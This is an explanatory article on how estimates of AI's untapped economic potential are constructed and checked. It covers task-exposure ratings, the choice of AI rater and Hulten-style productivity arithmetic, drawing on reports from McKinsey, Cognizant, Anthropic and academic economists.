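# How Estimates of AI's Untapped Potential Are Made and Whether They Can Be Checked

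## What an untapped-potential estimate claims

An estimate of AI's untapped potential is a figure for how much more AI could do, earn or save than it does today. Most are in trillions of dollars a year, some in percentage points of economic growth, and a few in shares of tasks or working hours. Consultancies, AI companies, universities and official bodies publish them, and people cite them in sales pitches, budget requests and arguments about training and jobs. Nobody can measure untapped potential directly, because it hasn't happened, so estimators have to build the figure from parts that involve a good deal of judgement.

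One of the better documented estimates comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that software agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion of economic value a year in the United States by 2030. The team listed about 2,000 work activities across some 800 US occupations, worked out which human abilities each activity takes, and compared these with what existing technology can do, including technology that so far works only in a lab. They found that machines could in theory take over 57 percent of current US work hours. They then modelled how fast employers would hand the work over and used 27 percent of hours by 2030, the midpoint between an early and a late scenario. To get the dollar value, they multiplied each occupation's adoption rate by its number of workers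 and their 2024 pay.

A hypothetical occupation with a million workers earning $60,000 a year would contribute $16.2 billion if machines took over 27 percent of their hours. The total across all occupations is $2.9 trillion, or a little over a quarter of the country's wage bill. Slightly more than half of that ($1.5 trillion) comes from automation that existed before generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. Without the adoption step, the total would be $6.4 trillion.

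### The subtraction

Every estimate of this kind is a subtraction, whether or not the publisher carries it out:

untapped potential = ceiling − realised value

The ceiling is what AI could do or be worth if people used it fully. Realised value is what AI demonstrably contributes at a given date. McKinsey's $6.4 trillion is a ceiling, and its $2.9 trillion is the part of that ceiling employers might reach by 2030. The calculation already partly subtracts realised value because it uses the hours people worked in 2024, which exclude work machines had taken over before then. The $2.9 trillion still includes anything AI has contributed since 2024, so quoting it today as untapped value overstates what remains.

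Other publishers don't subtract the AI use that already exists. *New work, new world* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, multiplies the number of US employees in each occupation group by their median salary, applies a score for how much of the work AI could assist or take over, and arrives at $4.5 trillion. It describes the scores as a theoretical maximum and assumes that work would shift "seamlessly" to AI. An article about the research on the World Economic Forum's website (2026) concedes that "theory is not reality", but it presents the $4.5 trillion under a heading about how to close the "value gap", even though the figure includes work for which people already use AI.

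Britain has figures for both untapped and realised value. An October 2026 announcement from The Productivity Institute, *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, describes an "AI ambition gap" between what AI could do for a business and what it delivers. The institute, an academic research body, estimates that closing the gap could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth. The figure for realised value comes from the Bank of England's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report, as described in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). Firms in the Bank's regular survey credit AI with raising productivity by about 0.5 percent over three years, which the Bank converts to 0.1 to 0.2 points a year since early 2024. Adding the two gives an implied ceiling of about 0.6 to 0.9 points a year, of which firms have so far realised between an eighth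 and a bit over a quarter. The sum is rough because the two bodies worked separately and the survey records managers' own estimates.

Both of those figures are in points of productivity growth, but many pairs of estimates don't share a unit. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the US had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay, and it is large here because most of the tools are free or nearly so. Subtracting this $172 billion from McKinsey's $2.9 trillion would be meaningless, because McKinsey's figure counts wages for hours of work, while Stanford's counts benefits to users that no one paid for.

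### The parts a builder must supply

An untapped-potential estimate requires a list of tasks, a rating of what AI could do with them, a value per task, an assumption about adoption and a measure of current use. The two American estimates use quite different inputs.

| Part | Yee and colleagues | Cognizant |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 2,000 activities, about 800 occupations | 18,000 tasks, close to 1,000 jobs |
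| Rating | 57% of work hours technically automatable | Average exposure score of 39% |
| Value | 2024 employment and wages | Employees × median salary |
| Adoption | 27% of hours by 2030 | None |
| Current use | 2024 hours serve as the baseline | None |
| Result | $2.9tn a year ($6.4tn without adoption) | $4.5tn |

Even with adoption left out of both, the two estimates differ by $1.9 trillion, though they were made two months apart for the same country and use the same task database. Some of the gap probably comes from McKinsey also counting robots and older automation. Some may come from Cognizant's use of median salaries. Where a few people earn a lot, the median is lower than the average, so multiplying it by headcount underestimates the wage bill.

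Nearly everyone who makes these estimates uses O*NET, a convenient US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For example, one task of a computer systems engineer is monitoring a system to detect potential problems. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. O*NET describes the jobs people have now, so it leaves out any new kinds of work that AI brings about. The government employment figures that the paper combined with O*NET also mostly leave out the self-employed and the informal economy.

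The rating is usually called exposure. Eloundou and colleagues call a task exposed if a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. The rating doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer whose research AI can assist. She counts as exposed, but she may end up with more billable hours and a better job.

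Adoption means actual use of AI by workers or firms, and it can be near 90 percent or near zero depending on what is counted. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations use AI. The Productivity Institute puts the share at 89 percent, but adds that most workers use AI for no more than one or two hours a week and that only one organisation in four has changed how it works to suit AI. BCG, the consultancy, finds business use in Britain both too narrow (the largest and most productive firms) and too shallow. McKinsey's 27 percent is a share of all working hours, a much more demanding measure than the share of firms that use some AI somewhere. The pace of adoption McKinsey assumes also changes the estimate a lot. *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ten European countries and estimated up to $1.9 trillion by 2030, with significantly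 less if adoption is gradual.

The builder needs surveys or usage records to measure current use. In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared its own records with the exposure ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, and Claude's work-related use covered 33 percent. The 61-point difference is a share of tasks, not an amount of money. It probably overstates the gap between possible and actual use, because Anthropic's data leave out people who use a competitor's model for the same tasks.

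An untapped-potential estimate depends on a counterfactual, which is the world as it would be without AI or with AI use stuck at today's level. No one can observe that world. Anthropic points out that the COVID-19 shock was so abrupt that its effect on unemployment was clear without sophisticated statistics, whereas AI's effects may be more like those of the internet or trade with China, which are hard to separate from the business cycle. The counterfactual also affects how much of a gain can be attributed to a particular policy. Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026) reports modelling by the Learning and Work Institute, a British research organisation, in which better AI skills raise UK output by up to £80 billion by 2035. Workers will pick up some of those skills by then whether or not anyone pays for training, so only the gains from the remaining skills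 can be attributed to a training programme.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

A sentence like "AI could unlock $2.9 trillion" tends to leave readers believing several things at once:

1. AI could do this task.
2. Using AI for it would pay.
3. People will use AI for it by a given date.
4. Output or jobs will change as a result.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. Cognizant gives chief executives an exposure score above 60 percent because AI can support work such as negotiating contracts and recommending policy changes, but its researchers admit that boards and shareholders may not accept this. Eloundou and colleagues rate the O*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed up this task but has not seen Claude doing it. Legal constraints, software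 requirements or the need for a human check can limit the use of AI for tasks it is able to do.

In McKinsey's model, how fast employers adopt AI depends partly on the price of technology relative to labour. But Yee and colleagues don't subtract operating costs or capital investment from the $2.9 trillion estimate. If AI does a job worth $10 in wages, and the software and checking cost $8, the employer gains $2 but the estimate includes the full $10.

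Most casual readers go wrong when they assume that freed resources become extra output. In an endnote, Yee and colleagues explain that the $2.9 trillion reflects resources that automation could release for other uses, and that their analysis does not cover the effects on GDP, productivity and employment. An accountant who saves ten hours a week and spends them waiting for someone else's figures has added nothing to output, and the employer still pays the full salary. According to The Productivity Institute, AI tools have more than tripled the amount of code that software developers write, but the amount of finished software has risen by just 30 percent because people still have to check, test and launch it. McKinsey's *The next competitive edge in business* describes its own finding, that machines could do about half of US work hours, as "striking but easily misunderstood".

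These statements also differ in how falsifiable they are, meaning how easily some possible observation could show them to be wrong. A forecast that machines will take over 27 percent of today's work hours by 2030 is fairly close to falsifiable, since someone could check it in 2031. The promise of $2.9 trillion "if organizations prepare their people" is not, because its defenders can blame any shortfall on unprepared organisations.

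### Who makes the estimates, and what they want from them

Consultancies produce many of the largest figures. The McKinsey Global Institute states that McKinsey's partners fund it entirely and that no outside business or government commissions its work, which rules out a client paying for a particular answer. But its report mainly recommends that leaders redesign whole workflows, and McKinsey sells that sort of help. Cognizant likewise makes its money by modernising other companies' technology. The market researcher IDC (2026) puts the increase in economic value from AI at $22.5 trillion and advises AI vendors on how to keep their customers investing, though it cautions that the sum is not guaranteed. Firms with an interest in large estimates don't always publish them. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* concludes that AI probably does not explain the recent rise in UK productivity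 growth, at least so far, because the largest contributions came from sectors with relatively little AI exposure and adoption.

AI companies have an interest in estimates that show a high ceiling and low current use. A high ceiling makes the product look valuable, and low current use suggests that customers have plenty of room to buy more. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) is a post by the head of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. It opens with the gap between people who take full advantage of AI and everybody else, reporting that the typical power user relies on about seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the typical user, and then describes what the programme can offer governments. Anthropic also sells AI, and it found low use and no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, both of which suit its interests.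 However, it explains how it built the measure and plans to repeat the exercise as new data come in, so outsiders will be able to see whether the gap closes.

Academic economists mostly want a measure that other researchers can use, and they have a smaller financial stake in its size. Anthropic, for instance, built its own measure on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. But some academic work has ties to the industry. Three of the four people behind those ratings listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the Productivity Institute's research on the ambition gap. Campaigning is another motive. The Learning and Work Institute's £80 billion estimate supports a case for investing in skills, and a smaller figure would weaken that case.

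Official bodies usually have nothing to sell. The Bank of England considered AI as one of three possible reasons why UK productivity had picked up since early 2024, and found evidence of only a modest contribution. But the Bank relies on what firms report about themselves, and a manager who has just signed a large contract for AI software has some reason to see a gain from it.

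## Rating the tasks AI could speed up

Anyone estimating a ceiling first has to decide which parts of today's work AI could speed up. The usual method comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who published their ratings in 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces those ratings through later work by universities, AI companies, research organisations and governments, much of it on questions the 2023 team did not set out to answer. The method is fairly simple, but it involves several choices, and one of them alone can change the number of "exposed" American workers more than tenfold.

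### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues used O*NET's list of tasks, each of which belongs to one occupation, and its list of 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", which several occupations can share. For each item, a rater judged whether AI could halve the time it took without lowering the quality, meaning that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

The raters had to imagine OpenAI's most powerful language model at the time, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. They also had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop. Then they put the item in one of four classes.

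| Class | What belongs there | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Work the model can't do in half the time, including anything that depends on hands or on a lot of face-to-face contact | Adjusting or repairing products after an inspection |
| E1 | Work that takes half the time with the model alone, through a chat window | Translating a text; summarising a medium-length document |
| E2 | Work that would take half the time only with extra software built on the model | Searching an organisation's own records; negotiating a contract |
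| E3 | Work that would take half the time if the system could also handle images | Reading text from PDFs |

The team merged E3 into E2 in all their results, so E2 covers both from here on. Negotiation is in E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model settle the dispute, although according to the rubric, many people would have to accept the new tools first.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' guesses. Under this rule, a task that AI shortens by 40 percent isn't counted as exposed, and a task that it shortens by 95 percent counts the same as one it shortens by 50 percent. So an exposure score doesn't measure the share of hours saved. If workers in an occupation spend 30 percent of their time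 on exposed tasks, AI might save as little as 15 percent of their hours.

Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The authors labelled a large sample themselves, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI did the rest of the human labelling. The human raters mostly rated broad activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity came from, and this caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant who emails a confirmation, and no single label fits both. This was less of a problem for GPT-4, which saw every task together with its occupation.

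Human and GPT-4 labels matched 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task belongs in E1. But both put only about 15 percent of tasks in E1, and raters assigning labels at random at that rate would match about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was just 0.22, even though the team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to the human ones. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 counted equally, so people and GPT-4 agreed much more on whether AI could help at all than on whether a chatbot was enough. They tended to disagree about meetings and negotiations, decisions where rules or customs call for a human, and tasks that other software already does.

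### One set of labels, three scores

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into a score for each occupation in three ways, where E1 and E2 stand for the share of the occupation's tasks in each class:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is their lower bound and zeta their upper bound. They prefer beta, whose half weight allows for the extra investment that new software requires.

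Suppose a letting agent has five tasks that take equal time. Writing property listings is E1. Looking up answers in the firm's records and checking this week's local rents online are both E2, because the model of 2023 could do neither without extra software. Showing people round flats and checking boilers are both E0. Her alpha is 0.2, her beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and her zeta is 0.6. An estimator who counts the workers whose jobs are at least half exposed would include her only under zeta, even though the task labels are the same for all three measures.

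The best-known results use beta. About 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. Under the human ratings, the 19 percent figure falls to 3 percent if only E1 counts and rises to 49 percent if E2 counts in full. Measured by tasks instead of workers, a language model alone could substantially speed up about 15 percent of all US tasks, and software built on such models raises this to between 47 percent (human raters) and 56 percent (GPT-4).

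None of these figures has a date attached. Eloundou and colleagues say they make no predictions about how fast the models will develop or how fast people will adopt them, so quoting the 19 percent as a forecast for 2030 adds a date the paper does not give.

### Credit for software nobody has built

The weight on E2 matters more than any other choice in the formula. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the number of US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5 for weights from 0 to 1. They used GPT-4's 2023 ratings, their own new ratings from seven openly available AI models using an updated rubric, and a version of the new ratings adjusted to fit records of which tasks people use Claude for.

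| Credit for E2 | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5m | 13.9m | 8.6m |
| 0.25 | 10.5m | 23.9m | 16.8m |
| 0.5 | 36.2m | 39.0m | 30.1m |
| 0.75 | 61.5m | 46.0m | 38.0m |
| 1 | 74.1m | 48.7m | 45.0m |

The 2023 ratings are so sensitive to the credit given for E2 tasks partly because GPT-4 put about 41 percent of tasks in E2, and partly because it judged every task in 86 occupations, including accountants and auditors, to be exposed. With half credit for E2 tasks, such an occupation can't score below 0.5. If 10 percent of its tasks are E1 and 90 percent are E2, it scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and all its workers count. If the credit drops to 0.4, it scores 0.46 and none of them do.

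In the table, whether exposure rose or fell over the last three years depends on how much credit E2 gets. The number of exposed workers is two and a half times what it was under the 2023 ratings if E2 gets no credit, and a third lower if it gets full credit. Neither change is a clean measure of progress in AI, because the raters and the rubric changed at the same time.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine what the weight should be, because it is the estimator's choice about how much unrealised potential should count today, and that choice depends on what the estimate is for. Data could show how many of the missing tools developers had built by 2030, but someone would still have to decide whether a tool due in 2030 should count now.

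Researchers can use data to answer the narrower question of how strongly E2-type exposure goes with AI use, relative to direct exposure. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) had nine AI models rate the work that people do in British jobs, and compared the ratings with workers' own reports of using AI. For eight of the nine models the estimate lay between -0.08 and 0.73, with an average of 0.33, and for the ninth it was 2.04. A third might be a rough guide for predicting who used AI at work in 2023 and 2024, but it has no bearing on a ceiling, which assumes full use.

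Someone estimating an upper limit should give E2 tasks full credit and say so, while someone estimating what workers could do today with a chatbot should give them none. Half credit is a common default, but it measures neither.

### How much of the day each task takes

The letting agent's five tasks took equal time, which real tasks rarely do. If writing listings took 40 percent of her day and the other four tasks took 15 percent each, her alpha would be 0.4, her beta 0.55 and her zeta 0.7. She would now count as at least half exposed under beta as well as zeta.

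O*NET marks some of an occupation's tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight in most of their analysis. They also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance scores and found little change. They admit that ignoring importance has curious effects, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, presumably because the task list includes desk work as well as cutting hair. Mouchel and colleagues instead estimated the share of time spent on each task from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do it. For its own measure, Anthropic asked Claude to estimate the time workers spend on each task.

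Even good weights cover only the tasks on the list. The 44 activities in the survey that Henseke and colleagues used account for about a third of British working hours, so their scores rest on the assumption that the other two thirds are much like the rated third. Anyone who multiplies such a score by a full year's pay is applying it to a lot of work that no one rated.

### Swapping the rater

Rating nearly 20,000 tasks by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied the 2023 rubric to identical tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), those averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and any two models gave the same label to only 57 to 73 percent of tasks. Multiplying a $10 trillion wage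 bill by the lowest and highest averages would give ceilings of $1.4 trillion and $5.1 trillion.

The choice of model can also change what researchers conclude about jobs. Yin and colleagues compared employment in more and less exposed counties before and after AI arrived. Using one model's ratings, they found that more exposed counties did significantly worse. Using another's, they found a slightly positive effect that was not distinguishable from zero. In *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the research, Yin says that one model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk and another rated 51 percent that way. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

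These numbers are easy to misreport. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations with high exposure, when it is the range of average exposure. It also describes the positive county result as a prediction of employment gains, which a statistically insignificant estimate can't support. Yin is one of the researchers, so a consultant quoting the article will probably make similar mistakes.

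Henseke and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern. The nine models ranked the work in much the same order, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair, but the level of their scores differed. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46, but many jobs score just below 0.5, so a modest rise in the average moves many of them above it. Similarly, raising the time-saving threshold from 25 to 50 percent cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent but hardly changed the order of the jobs.

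This seems to contradict the Northwestern article, which reports that the models' rankings of jobs barely correlate. The most likely explanation is that Yin and colleagues used the original rubric, which forces each task into a single class. Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities across the four classes, since AI can do some parts of an activity like "problem solving" but not others. When they tried the original rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's probability ratings, which is lower than the correlation between any two different models in their panel. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses its own rubric, about what AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and reports occupation scores from three models that correlate at about 0.97. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from asking a vague question and allowing only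 a few answers.

Agreement between models still doesn't make them right. Henseke and colleagues break each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + error that all raters share + the rater's own slant + noise

Averaging over several raters reduces the slant and the noise. In their data, it raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96 for all nine. It doesn't reduce the shared error, which is the same in every rating. Language models learn from much the same articles about what AI can do, so a popular exaggeration could appear in all nine sets of ratings and look like consensus. Yin and colleagues make a similar criticism, calling the whole approach circular because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring.

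Human raters also make mistakes, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs knew language models well but had a narrow range of occupational experience. The obvious remedy is to have people who do the job rate its tasks. Eloundou's team recommended this as future work in 2023, and Mouchel and colleagues say their own index still lacks a comparison with such ratings.

### Ratings from 2023

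The system described in the 2023 rubric is now badly out of date. It couldn't read a long report, look anything up or see a picture, which is why many tasks were rated E2. Mouchel and colleagues wrote their rubric for a 2026 system that browses the web, plans its work and uses ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. Under that description, the letting agent's search for local rents moves from E2 to E1, so the question of how much credit to give an E2 task no longer affects it.

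The updated ratings are higher for some occupations and lower for others. Six of the seven new models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did. They put far fewer in E2, between 12 and 24 percent. In the version fitted to Claude use, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The new rubric is stricter in one respect, because raters had to label the whole task based on the part that takes the most time. Some of the drop may also come from using fairly small models to rate what larger ones can do.

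Progress is hard to measure by rating the tasks again, because using a new model with the old rubric changes the rater as well as the date. Newer models have also been trained on text about how people use AI, so their ratings may partly reflect existing use instead of capability. One way around this is to have the same panel of models rate the tasks under both the 2023 and the 2026 system descriptions, so that any difference comes from the descriptions alone. Mouchel and colleagues also keep every dated version of their index, so that others can compare two versions task by task.

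The old scores are still in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November paper on working conditions, uses GPT-4's beta scores as its main measure. Anthropic's observed exposure also depends on the old scores, since a task rated E0 in 2023 can't count, however often people use Claude for it. Meanwhile, O*NET's compilers have added, dropped or re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, by Lund and colleagues' count. The scores are even less accurate outside the United States, because researchers have to match American occupation codes to local ones. A Danish study could use only the occupations that matched cleanly.

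### Scoring abilities or patents instead

Some researchers avoid rating tasks. A 2021 index by Edward Felten and colleagues starts with the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Ordinary people recruited online rated how closely each kind of AI application relates to each ability, and the researchers combined the ratings according to the abilities each occupation needs. Michael Webb's 2020 measure compares the wording of AI patents with that of task descriptions, on the theory that inventors patent what they expect machines to do.

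These measures are not interchangeable. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, matched six exposure measures to the same US census survey data. The estimated link between exposure and employment after 2022 varied elevenfold across the measures, and it had opposite signs under Webb's patent-based measure and the language models' ratings. They then applied a statistical rule for detecting measures that capture something different, which excluded Webb's.

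That makes the numbers more consistent, but the measure that disagrees with the others could still be the one that tracks AI, so an estimator can't identify the right measure by going with the majority. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that both Felten's index and the 2023 ratings largely capture how much thinking work a job involves. If so, they could agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with AI. Rai doesn't find the same problem in Webb's measure, but adds that no one has tested whether it measures AI exposure properly either.

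A more recent approach uses logs of what people ask AI systems to do. These logs record real behaviour, but they depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that consumer and business logs from the same company gave employment estimates with opposite signs.

### What to publish with a rating

Anyone who bases a ceiling on task ratings should publish the whole rubric, including the AI system raters had to imagine, and the dates of the ratings and the O*NET version. They should also state who or what rated the tasks, how much credit they gave E2 tasks and how they weighted the tasks. They should report the headline figure alongside the results from other reasonable choices.

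This doesn't take much space. For the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues, it could read:

About 39 million US workers are in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. In 2026, seven open AI models rated whether a system that can browse the web and use office software could speed up the tasks in O*NET 30.2. The scores weight tasks by time and give half credit to tasks that need software that does not exist yet. Giving those tasks no credit lowers the figure to 13.9 million workers, and giving them full credit raises it to 48.7 million. The employment figures are from May 2021.

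The worker counts combine ratings from 2026 with workforce data from five years earlier, which is easy to miss in a headline about exposed workers today.

A training agency choosing which occupations to help first can work from their ranking, which varies much less between careful raters than the level of the ratings does. A dollar estimate depends on that level, so whoever builds one should use both the low and high figures in every later step.

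## Converting exposed tasks into money or growth

Knowing which tasks AI could speed up tells nobody what the speed-up is worth. Economists usually get from one to the other by multiplying four numbers:

gain = exposed share of work × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

The exposed share comes from ratings like those of Eloundou and colleagues. The share worth automating leaves out tasks where AI would cost more than the worker. The cost saving is how much cheaper the remaining tasks become. The calculation includes labour's share because the saving applies only to wages, which make up roughly 60 percent of an economy's production costs.

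Suppose one estimator thinks that 40 percent of work is exposed, that a quarter of it is worth automating and that AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, the gain is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8 percent. A more optimistic estimator uses the same labour share but puts exposure at 60 percent, the share worth automating at half and the saving at 50 percent, and gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9 percent. Neither set of inputs looks outlandish, but the second estimate is five times the first. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, the gains would be $540 billion and $2.7 trillion.

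Both answers are gains in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. When it rises, firms usually invest more, so output per worker rises further. In the simplest models, the gain in output per worker is the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income, which turns 1.8 percent into 3 percent. Anyone comparing two estimates has to check whether each one measures total factor productivity or output per worker.

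### The rule behind the multiplication

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Imagine an economy that spends 2 percent of its output on legal documents, where lawyers find a way to produce the same documents with 10 percent fewer resources. The freed resources are worth 0.2 percent of output, and people can use them to make something else. In general:

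growth in total factor productivity ≈ the sum, over all tasks, of (spending on the task ÷ GDP) × (proportional fall in its cost)

For work that people do, a task's weight is its share of the wage bill multiplied by labour's share of income, as Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory explain in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The theorem is handy because it requires only today's spending and the size of the saving. But it assumes competitive markets and is an approximation that works for small changes.

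Hulten's rule fails for large changes, especially when a job contains a bottleneck. Suppose a home inspector spends half her time visiting houses and half writing reports, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. Each inspection now takes 55 percent as long, so she can do 1.8 times as many. The usual logarithmic version of the rule gives 3.2 times as many. That can't be right, because even if writing took no time, she would still have to visit the houses and could at most double her output.

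Large time savings also make the choice of measure matter more. When a task falls from ten hours to two, the time falls by 80 percent (0.8), the natural logarithm of the speed-up is 1.61, and output per hour rises by 400 percent (4). Estimators have used all three measures as the "cost saving". The choice hardly matters for a 10 percent cut in time, where the three are 0.10, 0.105 and 0.11, but for an 80 percent cut it can change the result fivefold. Using 0.8 assumes that people keep doing tasks in the same proportions. Using 1.61 assumes that they keep spending the same share of their money on the task that got cheaper, and using 4 assumes that they spend a growing share on it.

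The rule gives no weight to products that don't exist yet, because it weights each task by what people spend on it now. A drug that no one has invented has a weight of zero, however valuable it turns out to be.

### Which input causes the disagreement

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to reach a famously small estimate. He counted about 20 percent of work as exposed, using the ratings by Eloundou's team. He assumed that 23 percent of that would be worth automating within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision, not language models. He put the saving at 27 percent, the midpoint between a 14 percent gain in a call centre and a 40 percent gain in writing tasks. Multiplying the exposed share, the automated share and the saving by a labour share of 53.5 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years.

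The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8 percent. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, including McCrory, use a similar formula for three scenarios that run to 2030. The MIT Stone Center's web tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows these estimates side by side and lets readers try their own inputs.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Share automated | Saving per task | Labour share | Total gain |
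|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

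Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, one at a time, shows where their estimates differ. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.66 percent. It rises to 2.0 percent with Aghion and Bunel's exposed share, 1.4 percent with their share worth automating, 1.0 percent with their cost saving and 0.7 percent with their labour share. So most of the tenfold gap is about how much work AI will take on, which is 4.6 percent for Acemoglu (20 percent of tasks times 23 percent) and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. They disagree much less about how much AI will cut the cost of that work.

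The evidence on savings is not very firm either. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and most used models from a single family. In an April 2024 working paper, Acemoglu cut his total from 0.71 percent (based on the 57 percent labour share he used then) to 0.55 percent to allow for harder tasks, where he expected AI to save less. But nearly all the trials used models that are now old, so the estimated savings may also be too low.

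### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Tamkin and McCrory replaced the trials with records of real use. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI and how long the user actually spent. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours, and AI cut that by about 80 percent. They matched the tasks to O*NET and weighted them by wages and by Claude's estimates of how long workers spend on them. They assigned a gain of zero to any task that didn't appear in the sample.

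The result is that US labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster for ten years if everyone adopted today's models by the end of that period. Multiplying by labour's share gives 1.08 points for total factor productivity. (The text gives that share as 0.64 and a footnote gives it as 0.6, and only 0.6 reproduces the 1.08.)

Over ten years, this comes to 10.8 percent, about 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Anthropic's formula counts an 80 percent time saving as 1.61, so a ten-year rise of 18 percent in labour productivity requires AI to affect about 11 percent of the wage bill. That share is 2.4 times Acemoglu's, and the saving per task, measured this way, is six times his. The larger saving per task explains most of the gap, unlike in the comparison with Aghion and Bunel.

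The time AI saves is also the input with the least support. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 real software jobs and found a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, but the test covered only how long work takes people, not how much time AI saves. Claude can't see the time a user spends checking or fixing an answer after closing the chat. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, such as 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and at least one found that AI slowed people down.

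Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. The researchers multiplied each task's saving by how often Claude succeeded at it. They also dropped the assumption that workers can easily rearrange their day around whatever AI speeds up. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. Below 1, slow tasks hold back the rest of the job, as the visits do for the home inspector, and above 1, workers can concentrate on the tasks AI is best at.

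| Added labour productivity growth, points a year | Claude app | Business software |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for Claude's success rate | 1.2 | 1.0 |
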